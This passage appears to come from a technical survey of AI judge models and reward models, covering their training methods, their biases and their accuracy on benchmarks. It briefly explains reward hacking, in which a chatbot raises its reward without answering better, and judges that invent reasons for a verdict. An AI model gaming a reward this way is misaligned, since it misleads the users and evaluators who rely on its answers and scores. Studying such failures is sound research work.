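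The choice of judge can also change which chatbot appears better. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found a Kendall's tau of 0.87 between the rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.42 between those from Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tau of 0.42 means that the two judges ordered about 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently. On AlpacaEval, the judges agreed much more closely, with taus from 0.87 to 0.96. Ayyagari limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, which cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, and some judges may have penalized the cut-off answers more than others did.

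Ayyagari also listed 15 results one might expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. In one of the disputed cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Self-preference or the shortened answers could explain this disagreement.

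In Arena-Hard's 2024 tests, four judge models were given the same prompt, and the Spearman correlation between their rankings and the human one ranged from 70.5% to 95.2%. A developer who copies a benchmark's prompt but uses another judge can't assume that the published agreement with people still applies.

### Combining several judges

An ensemble, or jury, combines the verdicts of several judges. Suppose three judges each pick the right answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

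0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy stays at 70%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability.

Verga and colleagues used three cheap models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) as judges on Arena-Hard and averaged their scores. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, compared with 0.667 when GPT-4 was the judge. Together, the three models cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

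Each of the three models, used alone, also beat GPT-4, with taus of 0.676 to 0.730, so the gain from combining them is smaller than it first appears. The published correlations are consistent with a ranking of nine models. If so, the jury put four of 36 pairs in the wrong order and GPT-4 put six, a difference too small to prove much.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a clearer benefit for ratings. Averaging the scores of judges built on three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If one model rates too high and another too low, their errors partly cancel.

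Using the same model several times helps much less. Jayarao and colleagues combined the results of repeated runs of Qwen 3 4B, which took three times the compute. Accuracy rose by less than two points on every kind of question, and from 60.1% to 61.7% on the hardest chat questions. Liu, Shi and colleagues took a majority vote over nine runs of a prompt that asks for an explanation, and average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.2%. They also combined five different prompts for the same model, which reached 67.3%, slightly less than the best of the five prompts alone (67.6%).

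Repeated runs can remove random variation but not gaps in the model's knowledge. Different models can share these gaps, which may be why even unanimous verdicts from the Arena team's twelve judges often differed from the human voter's.

### When a judge model is updated or retired

A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, or stop offering it. Norman and colleagues note that updates sometimes come without notice. They completed their tests within five weeks, so they couldn't measure how judges change over a longer period.

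Yorke's earlier runs of the usual prompt, in May and August, used the same undated name for GPT-4.1. Between the two runs, 20.0% of outcomes changed and the score moved by 0.10 points. Identical runs on a single day in October differed by about as much, so this small check shows no sign that GPT-4.1 changed much as a judge over those three months.

The retirement of a judge model is harder to deal with. Its scores remain in papers and on leaderboards, but nobody can use it to grade a new model. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro model as judges, but Google's cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

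A judge model's successor may not be a close substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the ten models in Ayyagari's study an average MT-Bench score of 8.33, while Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64. If an old chatbot got 8.2 from Sonnet 4.5 and a new one gets 7.8 from Sonnet 4.6, the new one looks worse, but Sonnet 4.6 might have given the old one only about 7.5.

The two judges also rank models differently, so adding 0.69 to every new score wouldn't solve the problem. On Arena-Hard, they order about five of the 45 model pairs differently, compared with an average of about two between identical runs of Sonnet 4.5.

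The safest solution is to have the new judge regrade all the old answers. This is possible for Arena-Hard, which publishes the answers of many models, but not for a paper that reported only its scores. At Arena-Hard's original cost of about $20 per model, regrading 28 models would cost about $560. A developer who does this before the old judge disappears can also check which earlier conclusions depend on the old judge. Another option is a judge with downloadable weights, which no company can withdraw from people who already have a copy, though it will gradually fall behind the models it grades.

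## How learned evaluators are built

Most of the examples used to build learned evaluators record only which of two answers is better. Some developers use these examples to train a model that outputs a score, and others to train one that writes out its reasons. Developers can also leave the judge model unchanged and use the examples to find a better prompt for it.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model takes a request and one answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers typically start with a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs the reward. They mainly use the reward model to train chatbots to write answers that get high rewards.

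The training data consists of requests with two answers each, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, list reward models trained on anywhere from 80,000 to a million such pairs. The model scores the two answers separately, and the training process calculates a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, which gives the probability that the chosen answer wins, as in the Bradley-Terry model. On a leaderboard, that model gives each chatbot one strength, but here a neural network calculates a strength for each answer, including answers that weren't in the training data.

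Suppose a person preferred answer B about the blood-stained shirt, the one with the warning about heat:

| Reward for B (chosen) | Reward for A (rejected) | Probability that B wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.31 |

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and it changes the two rewards most when the network has scored the rejected answer far above the preferred one.

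The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both rewards for one prompt would leave it unchanged. As *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out, the scores are therefore meaningful only within one prompt. A reward of 3 for advice about a shirt and 1 for a sorting program doesn't mean that the advice is better. However, the model scores each answer alone, so it can't have a position bias.

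Neither a reward model's rewards nor the labels it is trained on include reasons. A label records that somebody chose response B, but not whether they chose it for its warning or its extra length. The network can lower its loss by using either feature, and the reward doesn't show which one it used. This allows reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to raise its reward without giving better answers.

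### Judges trained on written critiques

A generative judge writes text, usually an explanation followed by a verdict. The simplest way to train one is to have it predict each next token in many finished critiques, just as a language model learns from any other text. Few people want to write thousands of critiques, so developers usually get them from a larger model, called the teacher.

PandaLM and Prometheus are early learned evaluators from 2023. PandaLM compares two answers and gives a short reason for its choice. It was trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5, but people labeled its test set. Prometheus grades a single answer from 1 to 5 using a rubric the user supplies, and was trained on feedback written by GPT-4. Skywork-Critic, released in September 2024, compares two answers, and its larger version is built on Llama 3.1 70B. Lushtaku and colleagues included it as the fine-tuned judge in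 their tests of JudgeArena.

Developers can use preference labels to filter the teacher's critiques. *JudgePanel* (2026) started with 20,000 human-labeled comparisons from Chatbot Arena, had a panel of models debate them, and discarded the debates whose verdict contradicted the human label, which left 8,500 for training. The filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes, but it also removes comparisons where the voter was right and the panel failed to find the reason.

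This kind of training also gives most of its weight to the wording of the explanation. If a critique has 200 tokens and the verdict is one of them, the other 199 train the judge to write like the teacher model. The judge may learn to write careful-sounding explanations without getting much better at picking the right answer.

### How a preference becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning lets the judge write its own reasoning and rewards it for reaching the right verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained J1 this way, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

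The training data consisted of 22,000 pairs of answers, made without human labels, in which one answer was known to be worse. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. For 17,000 requests from WildChat, a language model altered the request and then answered the altered version. If the original asked about blood on a cotton shirt, the altered one might ask about coffee on a wool sweater. The resulting answer could be well written but would be a poor reply to the original request.

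J1 receives the request and both answers, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. A program can check the verdict even when the request has no single right answer.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the judge produce several judgments of the same pair and compares their rewards. Suppose six out of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct judgment gets a value of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = +0.58 and each incorrect one gets −1.73. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct judgments more likely and those in the incorrect ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the judge learns nothing from that pair.

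During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck both candidate answers for mistakes. Arena-Hard's prompt includes instructions for much the same steps, but J1 learned them because they helped it reach correct verdicts.

### Training against order bias

J1 is trained on every pair of answers in both orders, with both versions in the same batch. The paper also tests a consistency reward, which the judge earns only if it picks the right answer in both orders. With this reward, the 8B model's verdict changed with the order in 28.7% of cases on one test, down from 36.8%. However, the scores reported for the main 8B model come from the version trained without this reward.

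Adding such a reward doesn't always have an effect. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) gave correct judgments an extra point if most of the judge's verdicts were correct in each order. They later realized that GRPO had canceled the bonus. Every correct judgment in a group got the same bonus, so the rewards were 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 0. In the example with six correct judgments out of eight, this doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the final values are still +0.58 and −1.73. J1's verdicts did become more consistent, so its training probably calculated the reward differently.

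*MJ1* (2026), a judge for images and text, avoids this problem by checking each judgment separately. It swaps the answers, has the model redo the last part of its reasoning, and puts the original and swapped judgments in one group. Two correct judgments can then earn different rewards, and the bonus no longer cancels out.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. It learns from the same pairs and earns a reward if the better answer gets the higher score. Like a scalar reward model, it can't be influenced by the order of the answers, but unlike one, it explains its scores. It sometimes gives both answers the same score, which leaves the comparison undecided.

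### Rewarding the reasoning

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can pick the longer answer and then make up reasons for its choice. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-OPD* that this reward treats every token in a judgment alike, so it can't show which reasoning steps were good. Several methods from 2026 therefore train the reasoning more directly.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, have the judge write a list of criteria, pick a winner or a tie on each, and then give an overall verdict. A second model, the probe, checks the criteria one at a time. It sees the request, the two answers and a single criterion, but not the judge's verdicts. The total reward is:

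reward = verdict + share of criteria on which judge and probe agree + 0.2 × format

Suppose the judge compares the two answers about the shirt on accuracy, detail and brevity. It picks B on all three and overall, although A is clearly shorter. If the probe picks B for accuracy and detail but A for brevity, the judge's reward is 1 + 0.67 + 0.2 = 1.87. If the judge had picked A for brevity and still chosen B overall, its reward would have been 2.2. A reward based only on the overall verdict would be the same in both cases.

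The team's results suggest that this problem is real. When they trained a judge only on its overall verdicts, those verdicts became about two percentage points more accurate, but its verdicts on single criteria became four points less accurate. The probe can also be wrong. It was trained on the judgments of a much larger Qwen model, so the judge is partly learning to agree with that model.

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a judge with reasons written by people instead. The training data, HelpSteer3-Preference, includes a sentence or two from the annotators about why they preferred an answer. One copy of the judge writes a judgment without this explanation. A second copy, given the explanation, calculates the probability of each possible next token at every step. Training moves the first copy's probabilities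 toward the second's. The resulting judge outscored the earlier trained judges they compared it with.

In one example, the judge gave an 83% probability to naming "Originality" as a criterion for a story, but the annotator had cared about whether the details were factually verifiable. The copy of the judge that was given the annotator's comment spread its probability over other words, including "Correctness" and "Fidelity". The judge could therefore learn which criterion mattered, something a reward for the verdict can teach only indirectly.

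Hong and colleagues got the best results by training on only 30% of the tokens, mainly those where the annotator's explanation made the second copy less certain of the next word. They think training on the other tokens makes the judge more likely to memorize particular names for criteria. A judge trained this way did use a wider range of criteria than one trained on all the tokens.

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge to evaluate its own analyses. Given two analyses of the same pair of responses, the judge learns to prefer the one that led to the right verdict over the one that led to the wrong verdict. When it judges a new pair, it writes eight analyses and decides by a vote among only those it considers best. This method needs no extra labels, but an analysis can reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

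Training a judge on one subject can also make it worse at another. Su and colleagues found that training a judge on mathematics lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 71.9% to 68.9%. They therefore train separate judges for mathematics, code and safety. A single new judge then writes its own judgments, and the specialist judge for each subject guides it token by token.

### Fitting the prompt to human votes

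A developer can also use human votes without training the judge model at all. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched for the combination of model, prompt and settings that agreed best with votes from Chatbot Arena at the lowest cost. They considered every combination of these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Judge model | seven versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
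| Temperature | 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 |
| Answer order | one order, or the average of both |
| Form of the verdict | five, including a letter, a five-step scale and a score for each answer |
| Judge writes its own answer | yes or no |
| Judge explains its verdict | yes or no |
| Prompt includes an example | yes or no |
| Output in JSON, a structured data format | yes or no |

This makes 4,480 combinations. The researchers measured agreement on individual answers because comparing model rankings would have been much more expensive and less precise. In their tests, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters agreed with voters clearly more often than one with 32 billion, while the difference between their model rankings was well within the margin of error.

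They tested all 4,480 combinations on 400 votes, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 votes, and finally the best 400 on 3,548 votes. At each stage, they gave priority to combinations that no other beat on both agreement and cost. The later stages mattered because 400 votes leave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so some combinations would have done well by luck. The search cost about $2,100. Testing as many judges with AlpacaEval's or Arena-Hard's methods would have cost over $2 million.

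The best form of verdict was a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. Averaging the results from both answer orders also helped. Asking the judge for an explanation or its own answer reduced agreement, although Arena-Hard's prompt asks for both. The models in this search were from 2024, before most had built-in reasoning, so the best settings may differ now.

JudgeArena's default prompt comes from this work. The curve that turns its two scores into a probability is:

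P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

If B gets 8 and A gets 6, the exponent is −0.6 and the probability is 0.65. The number 0.3 is the sharpness. With a sharpness of 1, the same scores would give a probability of 0.88, but B would still win. The reward model's loss uses the same logistic curve, with the reward in place of 0.3 times the judge's score.

### Learning the rubric from pairs of answers

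Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, leave the judge model unchanged in one version of their method and train a second model to write its rubrics. They create the training data in four steps:

1. A language model analyzes each answer on the qualities that matter for the request, quoting the relevant passages.
2. A teacher model, Qwen3-235B, compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that explains why the chosen answer was better.
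3. A judge compares the answers again using this rubric.
4. The researchers keep the rubric only if the judge picks the chosen answer.

A small Qwen model is then trained on 3,000 of these examples. Given a new request and two answers, the model writes a rubric without being shown which answer people preferred, and the judge applies that rubric.

One prompt was for an executive summary of a company. The first answer was a short, complete paragraph, and the second was a long report, divided by headings, that broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge chose the report and described it as comprehensive. It chose the paragraph when given the generated rubric, which required a complete summary without unrequested headings or bullet points.

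Even if the judge is unchanged, the rubric practically determined its verdict in this case. The model that writes the rubric is given both answers and can choose criteria that only one meets, so much of the judging has moved from the judge to that model. If the rubric had required a detailed overview of the company's services, the same judge might well have picked the report.

### What evaluators inherit from their data

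Human voters tend to prefer longer answers. In the test by Salinas and colleagues, always picking the longer answer matched Chatbot Arena votes 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. On PandaLM's test set, it matched the human labels 60% of the time, though some of the longer answers were surely better too.

The reward model learns this bias toward longer answers because it lowers the training loss, even if nobody wanted the bias. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A model that ignores length has an average loss of 0.693 on these pairs. If it gives the longer answer an extra 0.41 points, it predicts a 60% chance that the longer answer wins, and its average loss falls to 0.673.

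J1's artificial pairs avoid this source of bias, but in most of them the worse answer responds to the wrong request. The judge therefore gets little training in comparing two good replies to the same question.

Evaluators that learn from another model can also inherit its mistakes. Raychev and colleagues trained a large judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using each story's vote count to decide which was better. It agreed with the voters on 79% of a separate set of pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. A small judge that copied it perfectly would still disagree with Reddit's voters on about a fifth of those pairs.

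Sometimes there are no human judgments to compare a learned evaluator with. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) builds a judge for Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Two models wrote the answers, and a third chose the better one in about 98,000 pairs. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't check the resulting judge against human preferences in these languages. If the third model favors stiff, formal Hindi, the new judge will probably favor it too, and a test against the same model's labels won't reveal the problem.

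Prompted judges also learn human preferences during training, which gives meaning to words such as "helpful" that the prompt leaves undefined. Developers therefore write down only part of the standard for judging and leave the rest to the model's earlier training. A reward model instead learns the standard from preference data, and when developers tune a prompt, they choose its instructions based on people's votes.

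A developer who wants to change the standard, for example to make brevity count for more, can add a sentence to Arena-Hard's prompt. Making the same change to a reward model requires new labels and more training. But the added sentence may have little effect, as Yorke found with the accuracy-first criteria.

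## Hand-written prompts and learned evaluators on the same tests

Whether a hand-written prompt or a learned evaluator does better depends partly on how the test defines the correct answer. Some tests use the answer a person preferred, and others use the answer that reaches the right result. The best prompted models of 2026 have generally beaten ready-made learned evaluators on both kinds of test. Training an evaluator is still worthwhile for developers who have many labeled examples of their task.

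### A Vicuna judge trained on Arena votes

The MT-Bench paper includes a small comparison between a prompted judge and a trained one. GPT-4 was expensive, so Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B as a cheaper judge. They used 20,000 single-turn votes from Chatbot Arena for training and another 2,000 to choose the settings. The trained model takes the usual judge prompt and both answers, then picks A, B or tie without writing an explanation, so its verdict is always readable.

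They tested it on the same Arena votes as GPT-4, about 3,000 in all. A verdict was correct if it matched the visitor's vote. The last column comes from their separate test with pairs of very similar answers:

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 65.0% |
| Vicuna-13B, trained | 56.8% | 85.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 46.2% |
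| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 23.8% |

The paper's appendix gives GPT-4's agreement with ties included as 66%, which matches its result on MT-Bench. The main table for Arena votes has 64%, so Vicuna was about seven points behind GPT-4, not nine.

Before training, Vicuna gave the same verdict in both orders 15.0% of the time with this prompt, and 16.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants. Some of the rise to 65.0% came from the simpler output, because 22.5% of the untrained model's replies were unusable.

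The results were good for such a small model, but the test favored it because its training votes came from the same site and covered the same chatbots as the test. The 85.5% also excludes every comparison that Vicuna or the voter called a tie, and the paper doesn't say how many comparisons remained.

### JudgeArena's test on newer votes

Lushtaku and colleagues compared prompted judges with a learned one on more recent Arena votes. They chose the 20 models with the most battles and 100 random English prompts for each. Here too, the correct verdict was the visitor's choice. The brackets contain 95% intervals, and the cost is in dollars per 1,000 judgments:

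| Prompt | Judge model | Kappa | Cost | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | 0.25 | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| Tuned | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | 0.47 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| Tuned | Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | 4.16 | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) |
| Tuned | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | 4.07 | 0.67 (0.28–0.87) |
| Tuned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 0.44 | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |
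| Tuned | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | 0.43 | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
| Tuned | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 0.36 | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) |
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.16 (0.12–0.19) | 1.14 | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 0.38 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| None (learned evaluator) | Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.08 (0.05–0.11) | 0.74 | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) |

The difference between the scores of Arena-Hard's prompt (0.16) and AlpacaEval's (0.11) probably comes from the judge models they ran on. Arena-Hard's ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash, with which the tuned prompt scored 0.17. AlpacaEval's ran on GPT-5.4 nano, with which the tuned prompt also scored 0.11. The tuned prompt's clearest advantage over Arena-Hard's is that it costs less than half as much.

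Skywork-Critic did worst. Its interval lies entirely below those of four prompted setups (Gemma, Gemini with either prompt, and the largest Qwen) and overlaps or touches those of the other five. All the setups evaluated the same battles, so a direct test of the differences might distinguish more of the judges, but the paper doesn't report one.

This is weak evidence against training judges in general, because Skywork-Critic dates from 2024 and its competitors came out much later. The researchers chose it because it was the best fine-tuned judge in the original JudgeBench study, also from 2024. They based its cost on the price of the ordinary Llama model it is built on.

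All the kappas are low, equivalent to roughly 54% to 58% agreement if two verdicts were equally common. The researchers also relabeled 200 prompts in English and French themselves, and their kappa with the original voters was 0.2. The paper describes the judges as outperforming this figure, but none reached it. With 200 prompts, though, the margin of error would be roughly 0.1 either way, so the test can't show that the researchers were better than the judges. It mainly shows how hard it is to predict a stranger's choice between two good answers.

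The intervals for the Spearman correlations are too wide to distinguish any of the judges from one another. Even Skywork-Critic's 0.48 could be as high as 0.80. Verdicts on single answers distinguish judges much better than model rankings do, as Salinas and colleagues also found.

Lushtaku and colleagues also checked their judges in other languages, using up to 200 battles per language. In three languages the interval for kappa included zero, so the judge might have done no better than chance. JudgeArena excludes those three by default and supports 33 others.

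The team compared four setups for estimating Arena ratings, all using Gemma 4 31B. The tuned prompt's average error was 54 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. This prompt may have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers kept the strength of the judge's preferences only for its verdicts. They recorded plain wins and losses for the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts, although both benchmarks normally measure how strongly the judge prefers an answer.

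### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) turns difficult questions with known answers into pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The judge has to pick the correct response, however well the other one is written.

In 2024 this was very hard for both kinds of evaluator. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and that fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B by 14%.

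Prompted models have since improved enormously. Norman and colleagues' kappa of 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 would correspond to about 94% accuracy if the two labels were equally common and the judge declared no ties. The table converts their other kappas in the same way and adds scores from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* and *JudgePanel*:

| Evaluator | Type | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
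| Claude Opus 4.6 | prompted | about 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | prompted | about 92% |
| Judge from the Indic project | trained to reason | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | prompted | about 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | prompted | 63.1% |
| Reward models of 2024 | trained to give a score | 59–64% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | trained to write judgments | 56.5% |

These scores come from different studies, so small gaps mean little. The studies may not use the same questions. Norman and colleagues used 350 pairs, while the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists 620.

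A judge that can solve the problems can do well on JudgeBench even if it can't predict which answers people prefer. Prompted models probably caught up so quickly because they became better at mathematics and coding. A conventional reward model struggles because it has to produce its score without first working through a proof.

The judge from the Indic project does have that space, and its score of 88.3% is impressive for a model with 26 billion parameters that uses only about 4 billion at a time. When the developers limited it to 4,096 tokens, its score fell to 83.7% because some judgments broke off before the verdict.

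Other learned judges have done less well. In *JudgePanel*'s comparison, the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B beat DeepSeek-GRM-27B by three to seven points on each of four tests. Llama is more than twice as large, but some trained judges with 70 billion parameters, including Skywork-Critic, weren't consistently strong either. Most of the specialized judges were also sensitive to answer order. The JudgePanel judge, about a fifth the size of the 70-billion-parameter judges, beat all the other specialized judges and the general models in the comparison. Specialized training can therefore produce a better judge than a general-purpose model, but it doesn't always do so.

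Judging is easier when the prompt includes the correct answer, as it did in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b judged 98.0% of the answers correctly, GPT-5.5 97.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 96.2%. But on the 47 most ambiguous answers, the same three scored 83%, 63% and 57%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 34%. The choice of model therefore matters a lot for ambiguous answers, though almost any current model is good enough for clear ones.

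### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench, released in 2024, has 2,985 pairs of answers labeled "chosen" and "rejected". According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with labels that people checked. Others pair working code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with an improper one.

"Correct" means different things in different parts of RewardBench. In one pair, a user asks why the second batch of pancakes browns much faster than the first. One answer briefly explains that the pan is already hot, and the other adds leftover batter, oil and the type of pan. RewardBench counts the longer answer as correct, so a judge that preferred the shorter one would lose a point without having made a factual mistake.

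*RewardBench 2* (Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench that uses new prompts from people instead of prompts from existing benchmarks. It has 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. In every group except ties, each case has one good answer and three bad ones, and the evaluator must find the good one (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

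Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the format, since the evaluator must pick the good answer out of four instead of two. Suppose an evaluator prefers the good answer to any one bad answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will prefer the good answer to all three bad ones only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. So the two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable, and 75% on RewardBench 2 can be a respectable result.

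Newer benchmarks test more specific skills. IF-RewardBench, from 2026, tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of answers from IF-RewardBench and the original RewardBench to 21 prompted judges. On 43.1% of the IF-RewardBench pairs, at least a third of the judges with a clear verdict disagreed with the majority. This happened on only 7.7% of the original RewardBench pairs, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes much between judges.

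Another test, RM-Bench, uses answers that differ subtly in content or in style. *Agent-as-a-Judge* compares trained judges that only reason with ones that can also take actions, such as using tools. Only one judge that can take actions, TIR-Judge, clearly beat the reasoning-only judges on RM-Bench. Tools are probably most useful when there is something to run or look up.

### The same model with a rubric and with training

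Most of these comparisons test a prompted model against a different, trained model. To avoid this mismatch, Cao and colleagues adapted the same four models in several ways. Their data consists of 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources, including MT-Bench votes, Arena votes and JudgeBench. They counted the answer that the source had labeled as better as the correct one. Some of these labels came from human votes, and others came from a model's preference or a benchmark's answer key.

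They set aside 11,765 pairs for testing and had up to 35,156 for training. In *rubric prompting*, they added six criteria to the judge's prompt. In *fine-tuning*, they trained the judge on either 256 labels from each source or all the labels.

They also tried *reweighting*, which leaves the judge unchanged. The judge compares the two answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A formula then learns from the labels how much each quality should count. The accuracy of each method was:

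| Judge | Unchanged | Six-criterion rubric | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 66.4% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand labels helped little and made two of the judges slightly worse. Fine-tuning on all the labels clearly beat the rubric on the three Qwen models. It helped the smallest model most, raising its accuracy above that of the 27B model without fine-tuning. A developer with tens of thousands of labels can therefore replace a large prompted judge with a much smaller trained one, at least for data like the training data.

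Cao and colleagues also used the labels to build the rubric. As its six criteria, they chose the qualities that best predicted the labels for each source in the full training set. A rubric written without any labels might have done worse.

The abstract's claim that reweighting is better than both other methods holds for small amounts of data, but fine-tuning on all the labels beat reweighting on three of the four models. Reweighting is also slow, because comparing two answers on 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 calls to the judge. A version with only six qualities needs 12 calls and did almost as well, with accuracies from 68.6% to 73.3%.

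Some of the improvement may also be specific to the data. Across all 21 judges, reweighting raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. On RM-Bench, style differences were so regular that the formula could predict the labels almost perfectly for some judges. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was four points.

The study also gives a reason why a judge may need adapting. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities. For one question about exercising at home, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better answer. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and the 18 with stable ratings all found the first more insightful. They evidently weighted these qualities differently.

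Agreement was lower on some of the most important qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Changing the weight given to each quality doesn't help much if the judge can't identify which facts are right.

### Do trained judges cope with unfamiliar tasks?

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges did very well on tests resembling their training data but had several limitations compared with GPT-4. It concluded that they couldn't replace GPT-4 in general, because there would always be tasks that their training hadn't covered.

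A developer can prompt GPT-4 to ignore style, grade from 1 to 10 or explain a verdict, but the trained Vicuna can answer only A, B or tie. It learned when to give each answer from the votes of Arena users.

Cao and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in Nectar, a collection of AI-generated preferences, but to lose in PPE Best-of-K, which takes its labels from benchmarks. Learning to favor long answers from Nectar would therefore lower a judge's score on PPE Best-of-K.

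Later work has qualified the 2024 warning. *JudgePanel*'s results suggest that a trained judge can do well on several benchmarks, so training needn't tie it to one. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which evaluates websites built by AI models, uses both kinds of evaluator. It notes that an off-the-shelf judge needs no training data, but that a reward model trained on enough examples from the same field can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

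Good results on familiar data aren't enough to show that a trained judge will work elsewhere. The fine-tuned models in the *JudgeProfile* study were trained on examples from all 17 sources in the test, so their lead over the rubric might shrink on data from a new source.

### RAND's comparison of grading prompts

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested prompted and trained graders on work that experts had already scored. The study, from the research organization RAND, used single-answer grading. Its four tests were:

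- **PERSUADE:** 235 school essays, with grades from 1 to 6.
- **HarmBench:** 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 for a refusal to 3 for full compliance.
- **BioTAQ:** 48 answers to specialized biology questions, each with its own list of required points.
- **TwistDNA:** records of AI agents trying to order DNA, scored from 0 to 6.

The researchers measured how far the grades were, on average, from the experts' grades, as a share of the scale. An error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 3 means the grades were off by an average of 0.3 points.

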